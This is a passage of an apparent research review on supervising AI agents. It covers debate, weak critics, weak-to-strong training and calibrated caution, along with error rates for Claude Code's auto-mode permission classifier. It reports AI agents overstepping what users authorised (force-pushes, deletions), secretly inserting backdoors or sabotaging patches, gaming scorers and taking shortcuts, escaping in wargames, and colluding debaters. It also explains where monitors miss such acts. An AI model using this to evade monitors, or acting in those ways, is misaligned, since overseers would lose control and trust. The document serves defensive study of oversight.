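| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a Python program | Both roles improve, supervised models faster | 10.0% |
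| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story told by a third model | Supervisors improve, escaping models mostly don't | 9.4% |

The gap in the last column is a difference in general ability. At 400 points, voters would prefer the stronger chatbot's answer about 91% of the time. The percentages are estimates from fitted lines, and they generally fall further as the gap widens. Debate's higher figure, 51.7%, is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks between two answers at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

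Even these estimates assume that developers use the best possible chain of supervisors, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Each step is easier than one big jump, but all of them have to succeed, and three steps that each have an 80% chance of success will all succeed only 51% of the time. More steps helped in the games where supervisors improved faster than their opponents. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a moderate gap and one for a large gap. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but a supervisor that has been fooled might pass the flaw on to its successor.

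Mafia and Backdoor Code come closest to testing judgements of intent, because the supervisor has to detect a hidden purpose. The Debate game tested correctness, and Wargames tested plans in a story. The code results are less discouraging than the 10% suggests. Stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. They were no better at hiding them, since supervisors caught working backdoors from strong and weak models at about the same rate. However, the backdoors were simple enough that people could often see them, and the models had been told to deceive.

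### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, a strong model argues for an answer, and the weaker supervisor decides whether to accept the answer after reading only that argument. Some experiments assign the strong model an answer at random, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. In "open" consultancy, the strong model argues for whichever answer it chooses, which is closer to how people use AI systems.

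Debate adds an opponent. Its supporters hope that an able opponent will point out a flaw the supervisor would have missed, and that the supervisor can then check it for itself. In earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a passage the judge couldn't see, but helped much less when the judge had all the information.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested the harder situation, in which nothing is hidden from the judge. The procedure has four steps.

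1. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution.
2. A second copy of that model, the critic, reads the solution and declares whether it agrees.
3. The two argue for two rounds, speaking at the same time in each.
4. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

The baseline was open consultancy, which leaves out the critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. A program can check the solutions to both. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so that a judge can't score well by approving every solution.

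| Task | Strong model | Judge | Share each solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 points, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 points |
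| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 points |

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The size of the capability gap between judge and debaters doesn't explain which pairs benefited, since Gemini 3 Flash had by far the largest gap and still benefited.

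The study's explanation is that a critic helps only if it can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can when reading the solution alone, and if the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions failed for the two pairs that gained nothing. The gpt-oss judge is the clearest case. Among its correct verdicts, it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% once a critic took part. In the rest, it mostly summarised what the participants had said. In the three successful pairs, judges did their own checking in 78% to 100% of cases. With only five pairs, the explanation is plausible but not established.

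Most of the debate was unnecessary. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and their scores were statistically indistinguishable. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second adviser who also argued for a solution didn't produce the gain, so extra computation alone doesn't explain it. A developer can therefore save computation by using one answer, one independent critique and one verdict. Before relying on this procedure, the developer should test on labelled examples whether the critic outperforms the supervisor and whether the supervisor checks the critic's claims.

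All of this concerns correctness, but some of it should also apply to intent. In the branch deletion described earlier, a critic could point out that the user never mentioned remote branches and that other people had recently added work to them. The supervisor could check both facts in the transcript. A critic is most useful when the session is long and the relevant lines are far apart, as in the experiments where debaters quoted from a hidden passage.

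A claim about what the agent knew is harder to check than a claim that a program has a bug. A critic can supply an input that makes the program fail, but there is no equivalent demonstration that a model understood it was breaking a rule. The critic and proposer in this study were copies of one model, and both were trying to be right. If the supervised model had a goal of its own, a critic made from the same model might share that goal and withhold criticism. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

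### Confirmation bias in assisted judges

People also defer to a capable model when they should be checking it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied judges who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave a first guess, talked to a GPT-3.5 model, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three.

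Participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time. After talking to the model, they were right 71% of the time. The model's own accuracy was 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers, a short form of debate. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it helped when the model was wrong. These participants moved less towards the model's answer in general, so the arguments may have worked partly by making them more sceptical. Their stated confidence was also a worse guide to whether they were right, because the model was right three times in four and participants who trusted it more were therefore fairly well calibrated.

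Some participants caught the model's mistakes themselves. In 72 conversations, they reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or both. This kind of questioning would fail against a model whose answers stayed consistent.

The second experiment gave judges more time and outside sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and half also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written for them to research when checking its answer. Experts confirmed that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one question on the list pointed towards the mistake. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it.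 After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

These results cast doubt on some earlier optimism. In 2022, Bowman's team reported that people talking to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse. Many participants may have answered what they already knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest, a strategy that stops working once models can answer everything their judges can.

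Recchia's experiments tested correctness with human judges. Weak language models showed a similar pattern as judges in a 2024 study by Kenton and others, which Recchia's paper cites. Hearing the other side did not consistently help these judges overall, but it did help when the model they were judging was wrong. Supervisors could be more likely to defer when judging intent, because nearly everything a deployed agent does is acceptable, and a supervisor that expects good behaviour can find an innocent reading of most ambiguous actions. Developers should therefore check whether an aid does better than approving everything, and report its effect separately for cases where the supervised model was in the wrong.

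### Critiques from a weaker model

A weaker model can help without giving a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model comment on a strong model's answer, then left the strong model to revise it. They argue that a critic can be useful without solving the problem or even finding the error, as long as it suggests a sensible direction, such as checking a boundary case or a condition that the answer ignored.

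They tried this with Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and used a related model with 3.8 billion as its critic. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the share of correct first attempts rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On a set of hard science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. In a separate test on 60 competition mathematics problems, a critic that could solve 40% of them alone raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two problems.

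It is unclear how much of this came from the critiques. The strong model got a second look at its answer, and the study did not test a second look without critiques. Another of its tests suggests that the second look itself may have helped. The researchers gave the model 16 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On IFEval, the model solved 77.8% alone and 90.8% with critiques. It still solved 88.0% when the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had turned right answers into wrong ones, where they could find them. On the science questions, however, the quality of the critique clearly mattered. The model solved 83.8% alone, 90.4% with ordinary critiques and 83.3% with the harmful ones.

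Jin's team also trained the strong model to do without the critic. In each round, the model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. A critique survives only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance. Training then reduces the distance

KL[ P(next token | question, answer so far) ‖ P(next token | question, critique, answer so far) ]

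where KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In effect, the model learns to write without the critique what it would have written with it.

This raised the average score on IFEval from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, the average rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The filter relied on known correct answers, which developers won't have for work that nobody can check. The results show that weak critiques can contain useful information, but not that a weak critic can train a stronger model by itself.

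The study tested correctness and obedience to explicit instructions. Explicit instructions express only a small part of the user's intent, and critiques may well help with the rest. A small model that can't write the software could still point out that the user never mentioned remote branches, and a well-meaning agent would then change its plan. But the agent decides what to do with the critique. If it is pursuing its own goal, it learns from the critique what the supervisor has noticed, and the critique does nothing to stop it.

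### Breaking the question into parts

Decomposition replaces a question too hard for the supervisor with several that it can answer. Examples include the five narrow judges that assessed inequality proofs and the labelling sheet for intent. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied decomposition to the user's intent before the strong model started work.

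Their system starts from a short request, such as one for a recipe-sharing website. It splits the job into a tree of topics, including core functions, business rules and design, and works through the branches one at a time. For each branch, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system summarises the answers, revises the remaining questions to fit them, and finally writes a document setting out what the website should do.

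The researchers tested this on 37 real websites. For each one, they wrote out the full requirements and gave them to a language model that played a user without technical expertise. Another model then measured what share of those requirements the finished document met.

| Model writing the document | No questions to the user | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
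| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% compares the tree with free conversation for Gemini, where conversation had made results worse than asking nothing. Compared with asking nothing, the tree improved results by 19% for Gemini and by a small amount for Claude. The simulated users also had an advantage over real ones because they could consult a complete list of requirements, while people often discover what they want only when they see something they don't want. The researchers ran a smaller test with human users, but most of the evidence comes from simulated ones.

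This study directly addresses the user's intent, but its method provides no evidence about what the agent is trying to do. The method could show what the user meant, which was missing from the record of the branch deletion. If the agent had asked whether "old branches" meant local ones, remote ones or both, the supervisor could have compared the deletion with the user's answer in the transcript.

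Another risk of splitting up the agent's conduct is that its purpose may be visible only when the parts are taken together. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a folder in one step and makes the folder public in another. A supervisor that judges each step separately may approve both, so someone or something also has to judge their combined effect.

### Training a strong model on a weak one's labels

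Another approach is to use a weak supervisor to train a stronger one. In weak-to-strong generalization, developers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and hope that it learns what the labels were meant to capture without copying the mistakes. For example, a small trusted model could label transcripts for intent, and a larger model trained on those labels could then replace it as supervisor.

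Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard experiment in 2023. They trained a small model on correct labels for some task, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. The larger model often outperformed the small one. The team attributed this to knowledge the larger model already had, which the labels only had to draw out.

Researchers report the result as the performance gap recovered:

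(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. A value of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. On average, the teacher scored 79.2%, the student 82.5% and the ceiling 86.3%. The student therefore recovered (82.5 − 79.2) / (86.3 − 79.2), or about 0.46, of the gap.

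Goel's team also found that students learn more from their weak supervisors than the original explanation allows. They looked at test questions that the weak supervisor got right and the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels. The student got 42.2% of these right, and it could only have learned those answers from the weak supervisor. A student that combined everything both models know would reach 89.2% accuracy, well above the usual ceiling.

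Later work used AI agents to search for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter one in predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

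Several of the agents' methods weigh the weak label against what the strong model has learned. In one, the agents looked for a pattern in the strong model's internal activity that seemed to track the truth, and gave less weight to examples where that pattern contradicted the weak label. This works when the strong model has learned the right answer and nothing biases it toward another.

The methods didn't transfer reliably. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second best recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The agents also looked for shortcuts, and one stopped using the teacher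 because the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

These studies tested language tasks, preferences between answers, and the correctness of mathematics and code, but not judgements of intent. The agents could submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against the correct labels. Nobody has comparable labels for the hard cases of intent, so developers couldn't search for a method this way or measure how much of the gap it had recovered. They could do both on clear cases and hope that the method also works on hard ones.

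That hope may fail in a way that is hard to detect. Jin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yang and others in which strong models behaved well on the kinds of request their weak supervisor understood but remained misaligned on the kinds it didn't. Methods that defer to the strong model's own opinion have a related problem, because if the strong model is the one people are worried about, its opinion of what is acceptable is in doubt.

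### Errors that similar models share

A second opinion helps little if it repeats the first one's mistakes. To find out how often this happens, Goel's team used CAPA, their measure of how similar two models are. Two accurate models will often both be right by chance, so to avoid just measuring accuracy, CAPA counts only agreement beyond chance, as Cohen's kappa does for annotators. It also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

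They then asked nine judge models to mark the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to its own. This was partly because those models were more accurate, but when the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the small Qwen model 41%.

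Across the 12 pairs, students also gained most from their weak teachers on tasks where the two models' mistakes overlapped least. This is only a correlation, since nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

Choosing a supervisor from another company may offer less protection over time, even though the evidence on checkers from different model families supported that choice. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlap more, even between models from different developers. They tested models from 2024 and earlier on multiple-choice questions with known answers.

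How similarly models answer exam questions is a poor guide to whether they make the same errors about intent, since those errors may come from the similar human ratings mentioned earlier. A developer can measure the overlap directly by having the candidate supervisor, its critic and the supervised model label the same sample of transcripts, then comparing their mistakes with the same correction for chance agreement. If two candidates are similarly accurate, the better choice is the one whose mistakes overlap less with the supervised model's. If all the models make the same mistake, the developer can detect it only by checking their labels against the human ones.

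### Calibrating a cautious overseer

If the supervisors are still unreliable after this help, developers can adjust how much weight the supervisors' doubts carry. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a way to do this while the system is running. The method needs a fallback action known to be safe, such as doing nothing or referring the matter to a person.

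At each step, the agent proposes several actions and scores each one for usefulness, U. A group of weaker overseers then scores every action, including the fallback. The penalty for an action, Δ, is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for it and the same overseer's score for the fallback, ignoring the sign. The system carries out the action with the highest value of

U − λΔ

where λ sets the level of caution. At zero, the system ignores the overseers, and at a high enough value it always chooses the fallback. Afterwards the system learns whether the action did harm, recorded as a loss ℓ of 1 or 0, and adjusts its caution:

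new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

α is the rate of harm that the developers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful action, which is a harm rate of one in twenty. Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm can exceed α only by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

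They tested the method on 300 real programming issues. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each issue, with different amounts of effort, and half the time it was secretly told to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. The least thorough patch served as the fallback. Ten overseers, each a separate call to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every patch after seeing it with four files chosen at random from the project. The overseers looked for anything suspicious and weren't told what kinds of flaw to expect.

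| Policy | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flawed patches stayed close to the target, but with a 5% target, the system gained only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that separate the fallback from the most thorough patch. An ideal overseer would have allowed the thorough patch whenever it was clean, so the Haiku overseers probably had trouble telling clean patches from flawed ones. The penalty may also limit the gain, because it counts any difference from the fallback, even when the overseers think an action is safer.

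The method's guarantee can hold even with poor overseers because it depends on the fallback and on learning about harm afterwards. With better overseers, the system falls back less often. Caution reduced performance less in a text-based adventure game with moral choices. With a target of 10%, the violation rate was 10.9%, compared with 21.5% for an unrestricted agent, and the agent's reward fell only from 54.0 to 49.0. When the share of sabotaged patches was raised from 20% to 80% partway through, the method kept the rate of harm within about two points of the target, while the rate rose sharply under a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

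In the experiment, the researchers knew which patches were flawed because they had arranged the sabotage. A company would have to find out through audits or later failures. The mathematics allows for reports that arrive late or contain random errors, but not for harm that nobody ever discovers. Overman and Bayati also say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong.

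The experiments tested whether actions were acceptable, and the method doesn't require knowing why an unacceptable one occurred. A deliberate flaw raises the level of caution by the same amount as an honest mistake. Developers could count only deliberate violations as losses, but they would then need an audit to determine the intent behind each action. If the audit couldn't determine the intent behind a violation, they would have to count it either as a loss, which makes the system more cautious than the target requires, or as harmless, which lets a capable deceiver make the system less cautious.

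## Measuring the supervisor's errors and setting its threshold

A supervisor's false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of unacceptable outputs that it misses. Recall is the share of unacceptable outputs that it catches, or one minus the false negative rate. Developers set the threshold, which is the level of suspicion at which the supervisor flags an output. Raising it reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Claude Code's auto mode is a useful example because Anthropic has published error rates for each of its stages and outside researchers have tested it.

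### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Anthropic launched auto mode on March 24, 2026, with Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Reading a file needs no check, and neither does editing one inside the user's project. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It omits the agent's explanations because they could persuade the classifier that the user had already approved a deletion, and it omits command results and file contents because an outsider may have planted instructions there. When Anthropic restored the agent's messages and the command results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because the transcript was longer and the agent's framing influenced the verdict. When Anthropic instead removed the user's messages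 too, leaving only the agent's commands, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Removing the results can hide evidence the classifier needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

Under the instructions on intent, the test is whether the user authorised the action. This is stricter than testing whether the action would help with the user's goal. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction to fix anything.

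The classifier first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block when in doubt, and then reasons carefully only about the actions it would block. This second stage can correct false blocks, but it can't correct the first stage's misses and may add its own.

### The published error rates

Anthropic's results from March 2026 show this trade.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
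|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The most important figure, 17%, comes from the smallest set. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52, and a few lucky or unlucky cases would change it a lot. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

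[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 9/52 and n = 52, the interval is about 9% to 30%. The same calculation for 40 false positives in 10,000 gives 0.3% to 0.5%, so Anthropic has a much more precise estimate of how often the classifier interrupts its employees than of how often it misses something dangerous.

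The interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to compare inputs for the classifier. A system usually does better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones, so the true miss rate may well be above 17%.

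### Seeing the danger and misreading the consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as permission. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of proposed changes for colleagues to review), and the agent force-pushes, overwriting the branch's history on the server. The classifier identifies the force-push as destructive but treats the request as permission for it. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

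On the labelling sheet described earlier, this classifier would correctly answer the question about what the action did but get the question about authorisation wrong. A test set should therefore include groups of transcripts in which the agent takes the same dangerous action and only the user's words differ.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on this weak point. They wrote 128 requests for work on servers and software releases in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that exceeded what the user had authorised. Some got through because the classifier does not check edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of the actions.

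The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did read. It blocked 29.7% of the unacceptable ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so its verdicts were no better than guessing. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to a different workload, and both sets of figures can be right if users seldom give such ambiguous requests. But a team whose requests are often vague should expect error rates closer to those Ji and colleagues found.

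### How many blocks are mistakes

A false positive rate of 0.4% sounds as though almost every block must be justified. Whether that is true depends on the base rate, meaning how common unacceptable actions are. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that really are unacceptable, is

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

where π is the base rate, R is recall and F is the false positive rate.

The classifier's precision depends heavily on the base rate of unacceptable actions. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are unacceptable. With both stages, the classifier catches 83% of the 10, or 8.3 on average, and blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 acceptable actions, or about 40. Its precision is therefore 8.3 / 48.3, or about 17%. The first stage alone would catch about 9 unacceptable actions but block 849 acceptable ones, for a precision of about 1%.

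| Unacceptable actions per 10,000 | Precision, first stage alone | Precision, both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 17% |
| 100 | 10% | 68% |

Test sets usually overstate precision because they contain far more failures than real use does. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 144 of 165 test runs were failures, and precision was 97% to 99%. The paper then calculated that a detector with a recall of 63.2% and a false positive rate of 10% would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% failed.

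The number of blocks is also poor evidence that a supervisor is useful. Gusto, a payroll software company, found that about 10% of its auto mode sessions included a block, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996²⁶), even if the agent does nothing wrong. Someone has to read a sample of the blocks to find out what the supervisor caught.

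### Choosing the threshold

Low precision is acceptable when false alarms do little harm. In auto mode, a false block usually causes only one retry. A precision of 17% would be much harder to accept if each flag led to an audit or a shutdown.

If the supervisor can estimate the probability p that an action is unacceptable, the developer should block the action when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false block)

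If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false block, the supervisor should block any output whose probability of bad intent is above 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. This threshold is right even though most blocks near it will be mistakes.

At a base rate of 10 in 10,000, auto mode's second stage removes about 809 false blocks and loses about one correct block. By the same reasoning, the stage is worthwhile if one missed action does less harm than about 780 false blocks. That is clearly true of overwriting a scratch file but may not be true of overwriting a company's production database, so a single level of caution won't suit every kind of action. Anthropic has since designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets outside the company, whatever the user has said, so it no longer has to make the difficult judgement about consent in some of the most harmful cases.

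Allowing more false alarms may also add little recall. Feng and colleagues' trained supervisor caught 33.7% of failures of the unfamiliar kinds described earlier at a false positive rate of 0.5%, 38.8% at 1% and 44.1% at 2%. Four times as many false alarms raised recall by about 10 percentage points. Adding the detector that checks whether a conversation's activations look unusual raised recall by 1.2 points at the 0.5% rate and 12.2 points at 2%. The best supervisor at one false positive rate may not be the best at another, so developers should compare supervisors at the rate they intend to use.

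A developer can set the threshold with acceptable examples alone, by choosing the false positive rate and reading off the score that produces it. This still takes more examples than many test sets contain. Suppose the developer places the threshold at the highest score among n acceptable examples. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below α, n must be large enough that

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

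Setting a threshold requires 29 examples for a rate of 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and about 750 for 0.4%. The examples must be independent, so a hundred sessions generated from one template count as one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a set of web tasks with only 23 independent examples, too few for even a 10% rate.

Having enough examples doesn't help if real use differs from them. In another test in the same paper, a threshold set for a 10% false positive rate flagged 14 of 75 acceptable cases (18.67%). A result that bad would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time, so the new cases must have differed from those used to set the threshold. Developers need to check the false positive rate again after launch and whenever the supervised model or its work changes.

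### Errors that no threshold can fix

Some errors come from what the supervisor can't see. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to remove old build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes the standard command, "make clean && make", whose effect depends on a file called the Makefile. In one project the Makefile deletes only the build files, but in another it deletes the source code and its whole history. A supervisor that reads only the command gets the same input in both cases, so it has to treat them alike, however strict it is.

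Wu and colleagues devised a way to measure false blocks. They built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command, but with harmless code in the tool. Blocking the twin is always a mistake, so nobody has to judge whether the block was justified.

When their own supervisor read the full conversation, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. They then ran each command in a sealed copy of the project and gave the supervisor a short report of what had changed. Harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%. When they instead asked the model to predict the effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but the supervisor still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

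They also ran auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier instead of a Claude model. Luna blocked 3.9% of the twins. Of the dangerous tasks, 62.7% ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked the agent. These figures don't measure Anthropic's own classifier, but any classifier that reads the same text has the same blind spot.

The result was less encouraging when the supervisor was a less capable model. The report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The method also requires an environment that can be restored. Wu and colleagues disconnected the network because a message cannot be undone once it has left the machine.

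Anthropic had some success with a simpler form of the same idea. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode on artificial misconduct inserted into real sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by telling the classifier more about the project, such as whether a repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though both figures come from cases built to find failures, so they don't measure the miss rate in ordinary use. On a set of cases that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of what the old one had caught.

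### Comparing the classifier with people

Even with a 17% miss rate, auto mode is a clear improvement for users who had turned off all checks. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step back for someone who reads every command carefully.

In Anthropic's study of paid testers, described at the start, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The classifier blocked 800 of these commands that the testers approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed, so adding their refusals to the classifier's blocks would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

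The study doesn't measure false blocks. Every command it scored was dangerous, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The study probably didn't test the typical miss either, because the vendor replaced an ordinary command with a dangerous one, so the session is unlikely to have contained much that resembled consent. The 89% and 13.6% figures therefore apply to the classifier's easier task, recognising danger, and don't show how people and the classifier compare when a user has partly authorised an action.

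Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for auto mode's safety than it appears, because users chose their own mode and those who choose auto mode may do different work. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, that alone would also lower auto mode's percentage. In addition, the harm was graded by a model that makes errors of its own.

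### The classifier in use now

The March error rates are for a classifier that Anthropic has since changed. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation for Claude Code, requests now go to Claude Sonnet 5 by default. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers review the actions instead, using a model that the documentation doesn't name. Users can also choose a different classifier model, so two teams using auto mode may have different error rates.

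Besides the user's messages and the agent's commands, the classifier now receives the project's standing instructions to the agent. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code also checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

The rules on consent now address the typical miss. To clear a block, a user has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous. Writing "you can force-push" is not enough, but naming the branch to overwrite can be. The approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing one. A user can also set limits, such as no pushing until after a review, and the agent can't decide for itself that the condition has been met. In a long session, though, the message that set the limit may be dropped, and the classifier then no longer has access to it.

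Stricter consent rules should reduce misses but may increase false blocks. Finding out by how much would require a new measurement with many more than 52 overeager actions. Anthropic would need roughly 220 to narrow the confidence interval around a 17% miss rate to about five percentage points either way.

### Estimating recall when misconduct is rare

Anthropic could collect 52 overeager actions because its agents take such actions fairly often. Deliberate misconduct is much rarer, so developers may have hardly any real examples of it. They can still measure a supervisor's errors in three steps.

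1. Fix the flag rate. The developer decides what share of live transcripts people can afford to review, such as 0.1%, and sets the threshold to flag that share.
2. Review the flagged transcripts by hand. The share that really are misconduct is the precision.
3. Estimate recall from a varied collection of known cases, since nobody can read the other 99.9% of transcripts.

Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts helps little with the third step. If reviewers read 3,000 and find no misconduct, they can be 95% confident that the rate among unflagged transcripts is below about 0.1%. A million unflagged transcripts could still contain up to about a thousand missed cases.

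The collection can include misconduct that agents committed unprompted in ordinary work, such as tampering with the program that scores them. These cases are realistic, but they cover only what someone noticed. Researchers can add scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, but the model may rarely misbehave even then, and the scenarios may not resemble real work. They can also instruct a model to misbehave and then delete the instruction from the transcript. This covers misconduct that nobody has seen yet, but the model often mentions its "side task" or acts as if it were helping the user, which makes the transcript unrealistic.

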